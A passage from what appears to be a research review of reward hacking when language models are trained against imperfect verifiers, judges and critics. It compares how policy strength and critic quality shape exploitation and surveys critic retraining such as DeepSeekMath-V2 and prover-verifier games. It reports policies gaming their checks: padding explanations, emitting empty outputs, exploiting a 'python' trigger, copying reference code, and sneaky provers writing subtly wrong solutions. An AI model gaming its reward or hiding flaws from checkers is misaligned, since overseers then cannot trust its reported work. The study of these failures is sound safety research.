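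The verifier with random errors ranked 31% of pairs wrongly, and all of its updates affected the policy. The verifier that checked whether the features settled the decision made a third fewer ranking errors and influenced far fewer updates, yet it did about as much damage. After accounting for both differences, Arunkumar and colleagues estimate that verifiers that score too high do 2.3 times as much harm as those that score too low.

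An overly generous score can reinforce a particular bad habit in the policy. If padding raises the reward, training produces more padding, which raises the reward again. A verifier that undervalues good explanations wastes some of the training, but it doesn't usually reinforce one particular bad habit.

A bias that raises or lowers every explanation's score equally does little harm, because training compares explanations within a group. One verifier used outdated rules and scored explanations about 0.31 too low on average, but the policy still reached 0.875, as good as with the exact reward.

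The direction of the effect is better established than its size. The verifier that checked whether the features settled the decision did harm in all ten replications with other models and software, but the harm was only 0.02 to 0.10. The estimated ratio between generous and strict verifiers was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5.

Using a language model as the judge did no measurable harm. The policy trained on its verdicts reached 0.865. The judge's selection error was 0.09, and it tended to score slightly low. However, the judge only had to list the features that an explanation cited, and a program computed the score. For that reason, and because this was a single run, the result is weak evidence about judges that must decide whether a step of mathematics is valid.

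Even a sensible quality measure can fail to detect an exploit. Arunkumar and colleagues tested the trained models on real access-control policies, using a score that rises when an explanation cites more relevant features and fewer irrelevant ones. The model that had learned to pad its explanations scored highest. It cited nearly every feature, so it rarely missed a relevant one, and on these access-control policies that more than offset the penalty for padding.

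### Errors that a policy can repeat

These patterns also appear with verifiers other than PRMs. *Checking the Checkers* covers 58 studies of flawed verifiers, most of which judge final answers, programs or whole responses. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on a random 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% under accurate rewards. In another, the verifier wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python", and the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate verifier. When such a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to use it.

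Some policies in these studies also produced responses with no content. Under one language-model judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Under another, 94% of responses became the words "Thought Process:". A policy can easily produce such responses by chance and needs no skill to repeat them.

Random errors can sometimes do serious harm. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the rewards. A verifier can also accept wrong work without teaching the policy to produce it. In a study of programs judged by incomplete tests, the training reward overstated how well the policy did, but this didn't reduce the policy's accuracy on new problems.

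The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and few of the policies have more than 32 billion parameters. All the mathematics runs described above also use Qwen policies. This is a particular problem for the positive results, because in one study even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21 points. A gain may therefore not come from the critic's judgments. Rahman and colleagues ruled out that possibility for their setup, but Gadetsky and colleagues report no such control.

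### No policy was clearly the better reasoner

In all of those mathematics runs, the critic had at least as many parameters as the policy. A policy therefore doesn't need to be superior to its critic to exploit it, but these runs can't show whether exploitation gets worse when the policy is superior.

Some of the policies may be more capable than their size suggests. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B might solve more competition problems than the general 14-billion-parameter model from which both Gadetsky and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues built their critics, but neither group compared the two on the same problems. If the policy did surpass that model, the results were mixed. It collapsed under sPRM but improved under uPRM and under the critic that explained its verdicts.

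These exploits are also easier to detect than the errors that cause the most worry about strong reasoners, which are wrong steps that look right in a complete solution, like the miscount in the ball problem. An empty response or an unfinished plan wouldn't fool a person, and a check for a final answer would catch it. Policies may rarely have produced subtler errors because cruder exploits earned just as much reward.

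None of the mathematics studies had experts label the steps of complete solutions before and after training. Without those labels, we can't tell whether the errors in genuine attempts shifted toward kinds the critic misses, or whether policies mostly stopped attempting the problems.

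## Whether a stronger policy exploits a fixed critic sooner or further

There are two main accounts of what determines how fast and how far a policy exploits a fixed critic. On the gap account, it is the difference in ability between the policy and the critic, so a stronger policy should exploit the same critic sooner or further. On the critic-quality account, it is how well the critic distinguishes good work from bad, and the policy's strength matters much less.

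Many experiments can't separate the effect of the critic's quality from the effect of the gap between policy and critic. Swapping in a weaker critic lowers its quality and widens the gap at the same time, so either could explain Kenton and colleagues' finding that weakening a frozen judge sped up exploitation. Keeping the critic and changing the policy is more informative.

### Two early answers

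In 2022, experiments with simulated agents favored the gap account. The researchers gave agents flawed reward functions and varied their model size, action precision, observation noise and training time. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. Sometimes the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold, which a trend fitted to weaker agents would not have predicted.

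Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found no such effect in language models. They trained policies to follow written instructions, using reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters as critics. A separate reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgment. It labeled the critics' training data and also supplied the gold score. During reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and then fell along this curve:

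gold score = *d* × (*a* − *b* log *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. The constant *a* sets the early gain, and *b* sets how quickly that gain shrinks as *d* grows. The curve peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1).

Larger critics had a smaller *b* and about the same *a*, which makes a big difference. If *a* is 1, lowering *b* from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a divergence of 7.4 to one of 20.1, and raises the best gold score from 1.36 to 1.79. (These values are illustrative.)

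Changing the policy made much less difference. With a 12-million-parameter critic, Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same divergence and had almost the same gap between the critic's score and the gold score. A critic with 3 billion parameters gave similar results. The larger policy drifted less per training step, so it would have peaked later if measured in steps.

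That critic was 100 times smaller than one policy and 500 times smaller than the other, but the result is weaker evidence against the gap account than those ratios suggest. Gao and colleagues caution that they tried only two policy sizes and could have missed a trend. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model actively, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can. And the critic scored whole responses by how much people would like them, so the size ratio is poor evidence of whether the policy or the critic was better at checking an argument.

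### Creative writing, with two kinds of judge

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested four policy sizes and got two different answers. The policies wrote stories and were trained with online direct preference optimization, in which a judge compared two new stories at a time and training made the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Some judges reasoned before choosing, while others answered directly. The gold score was an Elo rating based on the preferences of a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes.

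The table shows results for a judge with 4 billion parameters and about 460 training steps. The last column is the best gold rating under the direct judge minus the best under the reasoning judge.

| Policy size | When the gold score peaked under the reasoning judge | Advantage of the direct judge (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Near the end | −35 |
| 1.7 billion | Near the end | +113 |
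| 4 billion | Around step 320 | +135 |
| 8 billion | Around step 130 | +302 |

The directly judged policy's lead of 302 points means that the gold model would score its story higher about 85% of the time. The early peaks of the two larger policies are the clearest support for the gap account in any language-model study discussed here. But the larger policies declined early under only one of the two judges. Under the direct judge, larger policies did better and improved steadily, and the 8-billion-parameter policy was still near its best at step 450.

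Even under the reasoning judge, the largest of the four policies had the highest peak. The developer had less time to stop its training, but stopping at the peak would have given the best stories. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they don't claim to have identified the mechanism. The largest policy may also just have learned faster, passing through the useful and harmful parts of training in fewer steps.

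The result also counts against the simplest version of the critic-quality account. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than direct judges of the same size on a fixed set of human-written stories, but they produced lower peaks in seven of eight matched comparisons. One judge was a better reward at 79.2% accuracy than it was later in training, at 82.3%.

But the gold score might be part of the reason. The gold model came from the same family as the judges and also answered directly, so it may have shared the direct judges' preferences. When both judge and policy had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the directly judged policy's best checkpoint began with the same line. A different judge preferred the directly judged stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons, close to chance. If the gold model and the direct judge shared a flaw, a larger policy that exploited it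 would appear to write better stories.

### A design that crosses policies with judges

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) uses grade-school mathematics problems with known answers, so it doesn't need a learned gold score. It pairs policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with judges of different sizes, for a total of 12 pairings and 42 training runs. Some pairings have a similar gap between policy and judge but use different judges, so the design can in principle separate the two accounts.

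Each judge read a problem and a solution, without the answer key, and said whether the final answer was correct. Its confidence in "Yes" became the reward for GRPO. To measure exploitation, Wang set each judge's threshold before training so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions, then tracked the missed share, β. If β₀ is its value before training, then:

fooled fraction = (β − β₀) / (1 − β₀)

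Suppose a judge accepts 20% of wrong solutions at first and 60% later. The fooled fraction is 0.4/0.8, or 50%, because the share of wrong solutions the judge rejects has halved, from 80% to 40%. Onset is the step at which the fooled fraction reaches a chosen level and stays there briefly, so it measures how soon the policy exploits the judge. The plateau is the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150, and it measures how much of the judge's initial ability to catch errors is lost.

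Wang measures a judge's quality by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. The gap is the log-odds of the AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's own accuracy. This is the judge's lead over the policy, so the gap account predicts that a bigger lead delays exploitation. Wang chose two comparisons in advance to test this:

| Policy and judge (billions of parameters) | Judge's lead | Judge's AUC | Steps until half fooled | Plateau |
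|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 against 3 | 2.40 | 0.84 | 26 | 82% |
| 1.5 against 7 | 1.49 | 0.87 | 90 | 41% |
| | | | | |
| 0.5 against 1.5 | 1.76 | 0.74 | 19 | 98% |
| 1.5 against 3 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 37 | 65% |

Both comparisons go against the gap account. The policy whose judge had the bigger lead over it exploited that judge 3.5 times sooner in the top pair and about twice as soon in the bottom pair. In each pair, the judge with the higher AUC took longer to exploit, as the critic-quality account predicts.

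The policy that exploited its judge sooner was also the weaker one both times, which is another possible explanation. It solved 33% of held-out problems before training, compared with 61% for the other. A policy that rarely gets the answer right has fewer chances to earn the reward by solving the problem, so training could have pushed it toward exploiting the judge sooner.

### The same judge against both policies

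Four judges scored both policies, so they allow the most direct test of whether a stronger policy exploits a fixed critic sooner. Each cell gives the weaker policy's result first. The last column is the share of held-out answers the judge accepted at step 150 minus the share that were correct.

| Judge | Steps until half fooled | Plateau | Accuracy lost by step 150 (points) | Approval minus accuracy (points) |
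|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19 / 21 | 98% / 97% | 24 / 18 | 91 / 56 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26 / 37 | 82% / 65% | 8 / 2 | 66 / 31 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39 / 46 | 83% / 80% | 22 / 17 | 80 / 49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 192 / 90 | 37% / 41% | 0 / 0 | 25 / 17 |

The stronger policy fooled the judge sooner only against the best judge, Qwen2.5-7B, and even there the difference depends on the threshold. Most of the weaker policy's runs never reached a fooled fraction of 50% under that judge, so the figure of 192 steps is an estimate that extends past the end of some runs. At 30%, the two policies needed 49 and 45 steps, too small a difference to show which was faster.

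Under every judge, final approval exceeded accuracy by less for the stronger policy than for the weaker one. Whenever accuracy fell, it also fell less for the stronger policy. The test set has only 200 problems, so differences of a few points in accuracy may be due to chance.

The fooled fraction subtracts whatever the judge missed before training, so it leaves out one effect of the policy's strength. All four judges started out missing a larger share of the stronger policy's errors. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, missed 27% of the weaker policy's errors and 36% of the stronger policy's. This agrees with the tests on finished solutions, where critics caught a smaller share of better solvers' errors. In Wang's experiments, training didn't consistently widen the initial difference between the two policies.

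Across all 12 pairings, a judge's AUC had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the plateau (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so policies fooled better judges less deeply. The correlation between the judge's lead and the plateau was weaker, at −0.30, and could easily be zero. However, the two measures are nearly the same, because with only two policies the lead is the AUC on a log-odds scale minus one of two constants. Wang concludes that 12 pairings are too few to separate them formally, for either speed or depth.

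A judge's AUC doesn't fully determine its plateau. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B had AUCs of 0.84 and 0.83 on the weaker policy's solutions, but plateaus of 67% and 85%. Within each model family, the larger judge did better.

### One judge that was smaller than its policy

Wang paired a judge with a larger policy only once, using Qwen3-0.6B to judge the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. That judge was half fooled after 30 steps, while Qwen2.5-1.5B, judging the same policy, was half fooled after 21. Both plateaus were above 96%. There is no sign here that the judge's small size hurt.

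But this is weak evidence. The policy was only slightly better at reasoning than the smaller judge, solving 61% of the held-out problems to the judge's 58.5%. The smaller judge also had a slightly higher AUC than the larger one, 0.70 to 0.68. It came from a newer model family and used a different prompt format, either of which could have affected the result. And because the comparison judge was already at 97%, there was almost no room to see further exploitation.

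The policies in these runs learned to write fluent solutions with a wrong setup or an arithmetic error, and Wang found such solutions under both strong and weak judges. They are more relevant to reasoning than the empty responses and unfinished plans that step-level critics rewarded in earlier experiments. In one problem, the policy had to find the total number of pictures drawn by three people. It correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but gave the sum as 31 instead of 41, and Qwen2.5-7B accepted the solution. Arithmetic errors were about as common under the 7-billion-parameter judge (9 of 40 examined answers) as under the 1.5-billion-parameter one (10 of 40).

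All the judges answered with a single word and no reasoning. A critic that worked through the sum would probably have caught the mistake above, so the results may exaggerate how easily a policy can fool a critic that checks each step.

### Three policy sizes under one rubric grader

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) covers larger policies. A rubric is a list of requirements for an answer, such as mentioning a particular drug interaction. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each medical answer met each requirement, and the weighted total was the reward. Like step-level grading, this gives many verdicts on one response, but each verdict is on a requirement rather than a step.

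Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the requirements the grader had newly credited. They counted a credit as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it. The share of new credits that were wrong followed nearly the same curve for Qwen2.5 policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, starting at about 39% at the first measurement and rising by about 25 points during training.

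The measure is the fraction of the grader's new approvals that were wrong, whereas the missed share is the fraction of errors that the grader approved. It comes close to measuring how much of the latest improvement is real, which is what a developer wants to know.

Larger policies gave better answers by the panel's own scoring. The panel's score peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy, at step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter policy, and at step 400, when the run ended, for the 32-billion-parameter policy. The largest policy therefore showed no decline within its run, the reverse of the pattern that Raychev and colleagues found with their reasoning judge. Each curve comes from a single training run, so the order of the peaks could be due to chance.

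Changing the grader had a much larger effect. When gpt-oss-120b replaced GPT-4o-mini as the grader for the 7-billion-parameter policy, 15–21% of new credits were wrong, with no upward trend. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many mistakes in total, but they were of much the same kinds. For example, both graders often credited an answer that met only part of a requirement. Training also left the mix of mistakes almost unchanged. In this setting, policies produced more of the errors the grader already missed rather than new kinds.

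Probably none of these policies was better than GPT-4o-mini at judging answers. Mahmoud and colleagues also tried Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model about the size of the largest policy, as a grader. It agreed with the panel on only 62% of medical requirements, compared with 83% for GPT-4o-mini.

### Cheating because the task is too hard

A weaker policy can also cheat more than a stronger one. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained models to write fast code for graphics processors. A test program compared each piece of code with a reference version and rewarded it for being correct and fast. A 7-billion-parameter model often cheated by copying the reference version or by calling it whenever its own code failed, and it never learned the task. The researchers switched to a 32-billion-parameter model, partly to prevent this.

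Their explanation follows from how GRPO normalizes rewards. Suppose that 1 of 16 attempts cheats successfully and the other 15 fail. After normalization, the cheating attempt has an advantage of about 3.9. If a stronger policy also writes eight honest solutions that score equally well, the cheating attempt and the honest solutions each have an advantage of about 0.9. Training therefore reinforces the same cheating attempt more than four times as strongly when every other attempt fails.

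The stronger model also cheated, but less obviously. When a task asked it to combine several operations into one, it sometimes combined only the simple ones and used the existing library for the compute-heavy one. Baronio and colleagues responded with stricter format checks. They report no cheating rates, and their reward came from a program rather than a critic. The case therefore shows how a weak policy can end up cheating more, but not how often that happens.

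A simple bound gives another reason to expect more trouble from weak policies. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, notes that a judge's approval rate can exceed a policy's accuracy by at most the policy's error rate, since the judge can wrongly approve only wrong answers. The approval rate can therefore overstate accuracy by up to 80 percentage points for a policy that is right 20% of the time, but by at most 10 for one that is right 90% of the time.

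In Zhou's experiments, Qwen3 models learned from their own verdicts on their answers. One had to answer without showing its reasoning, which held its accuracy near 20%. The share of its answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94% with no improvement in accuracy, so it ended about 74 points above accuracy. When the same model could reason step by step on a related set of problems, it started at 84% accuracy, and its approval rate was only about 9 points too high. The policy and judge were the same model in both cases, so a gap between them can't explain the difference.

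The second model still ended up approving 54% of its wrong answers, so a small overstatement can go with a high missed share.

### The studies compared

The table lists the language-model studies. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Study | Policies | Critic | Gold measure | Result with a stronger policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2 and 6 | Reward models (0.012 and 3) scoring whole responses | A larger reward model | Peak at almost the same divergence |
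| Raychev and colleagues | 0.6 to 8 | Judge (4) that reasons, then picks a story | Model trained on reader votes | Higher peak for the largest, but an earlier decline |
| Raychev and colleagues | 0.6 to 8 | Judge (4) that picks a story directly | Model trained on reader votes | Better throughout |
| Wang | 0.5 and 1.5 | Judges (0.6 to 8) giving one verdict per solution | Answer key | No consistent change in speed; smaller overstatement |
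| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7, 14 and 32 | GPT-4o-mini, one verdict per requirement | Panel of three frontier models | Same rise in wrong credits; better answers |
| Baronio and colleagues | 7 and 32 | Test program | Inspection of the code | Weaker policy cheated often and failed to learn |
| Zhou | 1.7 to 14 | The policy itself, one verdict per answer | Answer key | Less room for overstatement at higher accuracy |

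### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they use different measures. Gao and colleagues measured speed by divergence from the original policy, while Raychev and colleagues counted training steps. A larger policy that moves further in each step could peak after fewer steps but at the same divergence. Wang's fooled fraction is calculated only from wrong solutions, so it can rise quickly even while the policy makes fewer errors.

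Another part comes from how often a policy can earn the reward by doing the task well. On grade-school problems and programming tasks, a stronger policy's extra correct solutions seem to have mattered more than any greater skill at finding convincing errors. A story has no correct answer, so a policy that keeps training against a story judge may have little left to learn except what the judge scores highly. This could be why the clearest sign of a gap effect comes from creative writing, though the direct judge showed no such effect there.

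The quality of a critic is also hard to separate from the policy it grades. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, study tasks where success requires two things, such as the right format and the right answer, and a verifier checks only one of them. If *m* is the share of failures that already pass what the verifier checks, then:

AUC = (1 − *m*) × AUC on failures it should catch + *m* × AUC on the others

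A perfect format checker has an AUC of 1 on badly formatted failures and 0.5, or chance, on correctly formatted ones, so its overall AUC is 1 − *m*/2, where *m* is the share of failures with the right format. In one experiment, training raised a policy's success rate from 30% to 65% and *m* from 16% to 96%. That increase in *m* would lower a perfect format checker's AUC from 0.92 to 0.52. The AUC of the learned checker that Cieślak and Łubiński tested fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although it could still spot a badly formatted answer almost every time.

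If a step-level critic checks arithmetic well but misses bad assumptions, its AUC could fall as the policy stops making arithmetic mistakes. One researcher might attribute the drop to the critic's quality and another to the gap between the policy and the critic, but both would be describing the same change. Wang's judges had a lower AUC on the stronger policy's solutions in all four cases, so AUC in that study partly reflects the policy's strength.

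Measuring the critic on a fixed set of examples that doesn't depend on the policy would be better. Arunkumar and colleagues did this for their access-control verifiers, and the measurements predicted which kind of failure each verifier would cause. But the amount of harm varied between replications, and all five of their preregistered explanations for this failed. So with policies of similar size, something other than the critic's quality or a gap in size can considerably change how far a policy exploits the critic. That makes single runs, like those at each policy size in the rubric study, hard to interpret.

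The evidence suggests that how far exploitation goes depends mainly on the critic's quality. Better critics helped in most comparisons, and the exceptions mostly involve measures of quality that don't reflect how a critic behaves during training. Stronger policies don't exploit the critic consistently faster or slower than weaker ones. In every study that reports gold scores for several policy sizes, the larger policy had a higher peak gold score. But the 2022 experiments found sudden drops past a threshold, and Wang notes that comparing two policy sizes can't rule out such drops.

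A critic's ability to solve problems could also matter more once the policy overtakes it. Zhou found that a judge approved 72% of wrong answers, but only 1% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. If the judge's answer is independent, it can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it approves can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. That limit was 7% in Zhou's tests. For a critic that fails 70% of the problems its policy gets wrong, the limit is 70%, which offers little protection. Such a critic would also reject correct solutions to problems it can't solve.

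None of the studies in the table tests a step-level critic that is clearly a weaker reasoner than its policy. Gao and colleagues used critics far smaller than their policies, but those critics scored whole responses. Wang's smallest judge was about as good at solving the problems as its policy, and it also gave one verdict per solution. Kenton and colleagues used a judge weaker than the policy, but it judged final answers. To fill this gap, researchers would need one frozen step-level critic, policies with solve rates below, near and well above the critic's, and expert labels for the steps.

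## Retraining the critic on the policy's newest output

When a policy learns to exploit a weakness in its critic, the developer can collect the solutions that exploit it, label them, and train the critic to reject them. This co-training needs fresh examples, because an old collection of errors won't include the ones the policy has just learned to make. It also needs labels from a source other than the critic, or the critic will only learn to keep accepting what it already accepts. Balcan and colleagues proved a guarantee for a critic that keeps learning, but it assumes an oracle that always gives the right verdict. Real systems have to use a substitute, which limits the errors the critic can learn to catch.

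### DeepSeekMath-V2: a verifier for proofs

In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes mathematical proofs. A proof usually has no final answer to compare with a key, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to grade the proofs.

The verifier's training data came from 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs, which an earlier DeepSeek model attempted. Mathematical experts scored a random sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0. The verifier learned to list the issues in a proof and then give the whole proof a single score. Its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s*′ was its score and *s* was the experts' score.

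This reward had a loophole, because a verifier could give a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. The critics that Kong and colleagues tested often rejected invalid proofs for inadequate reasons, which inflated their rejection rates by an average of 12.3 percentage points.

Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws reported in the verifier's analysis exist and justify the score. They trained it on analyses graded by experts, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier still predicted proof scores as accurately as before. But because the meta-verifier's score was also part of the reward, some of the increase could be reward hacking.

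### What the generator learns to admit

The proof generator starts as a copy of the verifier and trains with the verifier's score as its reward. When Shao and colleagues asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made self-assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

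The verifier provides the proof score. The self-assessment score depends on how closely the generator's own rating matches the verifier's, and on whether the problems the generator describes are real.

Suppose a proof has a fatal flaw. If the verifier catches it, the generator receives a reward of up to 0.24 for reporting the flaw and nothing for claiming that the proof is correct. If the verifier misses the flaw and gives the proof full marks, the generator receives up to 1 for claiming that the proof is correct, but only 0.76 for reporting the flaw and rating the proof 0, because its rating no longer matches the verifier's. The reward therefore encourages honesty only about flaws that the verifier detects, and a generator that reasons better than its verifier would lose reward by pointing out flaws the verifier missed.

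### Labels without people

As the generator improved, its new proofs became training data for the verifier. Labeling them took experts longer and longer, because the problems got harder and the errors subtler. Shao and colleagues first sped this up by showing the experts flaws that the verifier had flagged. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced the experts entirely:

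1. The verifier analyzes each proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a flaw, also several times, and a majority decides whether the analysis is valid.
3. If enough of the lowest-scoring analyses are valid, the proof gets that lowest score.
4. If none of the analyses reports a flaw that the meta-verifier confirms, the proof gets a 1.
5. In any other case, the researchers discard the proof or send it to experts.

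Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they give no figures. The fourth rule is the most worrying. If a proof has a flaw that the verifier never detects, the proof enters the training data as a correct one, and training then rewards the verifier for accepting it, which can reinforce the blind spot.

### What repeated checking can find

If each check finds a flaw with probability *p* and the checks are independent, at least one of *n* checks finds it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

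| Chance that one check finds the flaw | Chance that at least one of 64 checks finds it | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 59 |
| 1% | 47% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |
| 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

A verifier can learn from its own output because many checks find a flaw that a single check usually misses. Training on the resulting label can teach the verifier to find such flaws on the first try. If none of the checks finds the flaw, the verifier has nothing to learn from.

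Suppose a verifier checks 100 flawed proofs. A single check has a 50% chance of finding the flaw in each of 50 proofs, a 5% chance in each of 30, a 0.1% chance in each of 10, and no chance in the other 10. Checking each proof once would find about a quarter of the flaws, and checking each one 64 times would find about four-fifths. About 95% of the flaws still undetected would be in the last 20 proofs, where the verifier rarely or never finds them.

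More checks also produce more false alarms. If each check of a correct proof has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a flaw, 64 checks will raise at least one false alarm for 47% of correct proofs. The meta-verifier makes the procedure workable because, as Shao and colleagues note, confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. Requiring several valid analyses gives more protection against false alarms but discards useful examples. With a threshold of three, if each check has a 5% chance of finding a proof's flaw, the proof would get the right label only 63% of the time, even if the meta-verifier made no mistakes. About a third of such proofs would fall under the fifth rule.

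The formula also assumes that every check has the same chance of success. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports a test of three standard checking systems, each run three times on 21 proofs. They repeatedly accepted invalid proofs and raised unfounded objections to valid ones. An agent that checked every step more strictly found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and approved 8 of the 11 valid ones. Three attempts can't show that a system would never find a flaw, since a flaw with a 5% chance of detection on each attempt would escape all three 86% of the time. But changing the method of checking helped where repetition did not, much as varied prompts helped in the experiments by Naik and colleagues.

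### Who graded the results

For the hardest contests, DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote 64 proofs per problem and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 checks. Experts graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem. Other tests relied on the system's own verifier.

| Test | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 (6 problems) | 5 solved, 83.3% of points | Experts |
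| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 (6 problems) | 4 solved and partial credit on another, 73.8% of points | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, a North American undergraduate contest (12 problems) | 11 solved, 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench (60 problems) | Ahead of Google DeepMind's gold-medal system on the basic half, close to it on the advanced half | Experts |
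| In-house problems (91) | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas | Its own verifier |
| Olympiad shortlist 2024 (31 problems) | Higher scores with more rounds of revision | Its own verifier |

The expert grades are good evidence that the verifier's rewards improved real proofs. The self-graded results are much weaker evidence, because a verifier doesn't deduct marks for errors it fails to detect. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini also favors the only model trained to satisfy this series of verifiers.

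The system fully solved 20 of 24 problems across the three contests, and all 20 proofs had passed every check. Even if no wrong proof passed, a sample this small is statistically compatible with an error rate of up to 14% among accepted proofs. The problems also had known solutions, so the experts could grade the proofs reliably.

Shao and colleagues did not train a generator against a frozen verifier for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the success came from retraining the verifier. In the contests, a single model both wrote and checked the proofs, so the generator did not have a weaker critic.

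### Prover–verifier games: a much smaller critic

An earlier OpenAI study did give the critic a large disadvantage. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, had a prover write solutions to grade-school math problems while a verifier scored each solution as a whole. Both came from the GPT-4 family, but the verifier in the main experiment had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round of the game had two stages:

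1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds. An answer key supplied the labels.
2. The prover trained against the new verifier in two roles, depending on its prompt. A "helpful" prover earned reward for convincing solutions that were correct, and a "sneaky" prover earned it for convincing solutions that were wrong.

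Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and its errors became subtler. Early solutions often had several obvious mistakes, while later ones might have a single error in translating words into an equation. The sneaky prover kept giving the verifier hard examples, including errors that a policy trained to be correct might rarely make.

The helpful prover solved more problems than the original model, and people found its solutions just as easy to judge. A prover trained only for correct answers solved even more, but its solutions became so hard to follow that people with 45 seconds to judge each one did worse. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy gap between the two provers a legibility tax. They suggest that having one model solve the problem however works best and another rewrite the solution for checking might reduce the tax.

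As a further test, new sneaky provers were trained against the verifiers with three different rewards. After the first round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted all three attacks for at least 8,000 training steps. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the fifth round. When verifiers had only a ten-thousandth, the game became unstable and produced weak provers.

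Surprisingly, a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds either. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though poorly tuned settings may explain the failures at both extremes of verifier size. If they are right about similarity, a system like DeepSeekMath-V2, whose critic resembles its prover, has a disadvantage that a smaller, different critic might avoid.

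In a variation closer to ordinary training, the prover had no assigned role, and its only reward was the verifier's score. The researchers trained it until its accuracy fell below 20%, then added its solutions to the verifier's training data and started again. Accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, so retraining helped, although one size of verifier lost some of its gains.

Correct labels don't guarantee that a verifier learns to check the reasoning. When Kirchner and colleagues used a reward that put more weight on correctness (or, for the sneaky prover, incorrectness) than on being convincing, the sneaky prover did not consistently take longer to succeed. They suspect the helpful and sneaky provers had come to write in different styles, so the verifier could tell right solutions from wrong ones without checking the mathematics.

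### Frozen and updated critics compared

Direct comparisons of frozen and updated critics come from smaller models. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained policies with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Their critic, a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model, saw the reference answer and scored the whole solution. At each training step, they updated the critic on pairs of a correct solution by the policy and a rewritten version with a wrong answer. A simple program picked the correct solutions by comparing final answers. In a test, it rejected 37% of correct responses, but 96% of the responses it accepted were correct, so it was a reliable source of positive examples.

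Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, used a critic to give advice instead of rewards. Their method, ECHO, trains agents on four tasks: shopping on a simulated website, household chores, science experiments and answering questions by search. The agent makes an attempt, the critic writes eight critiques of it, and the agent tries again with each critique. The task's own scoring program grades every attempt. If the score rises from *s*₀ to *s*₁, on a scale from 0 to 1, the critic earns:

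log((1.1 − *s*₀) / (1.1 − *s*₁))

An improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29, while one from 0.10 to 0.15 earns only 0.05. This encourages the critic to look for the small faults that remain in good work.

The table shows average scores over five mathematics benchmarks for Cooper and over the four tasks for ECHO. "No critic" means the policy trained only on answer checks or task scores.

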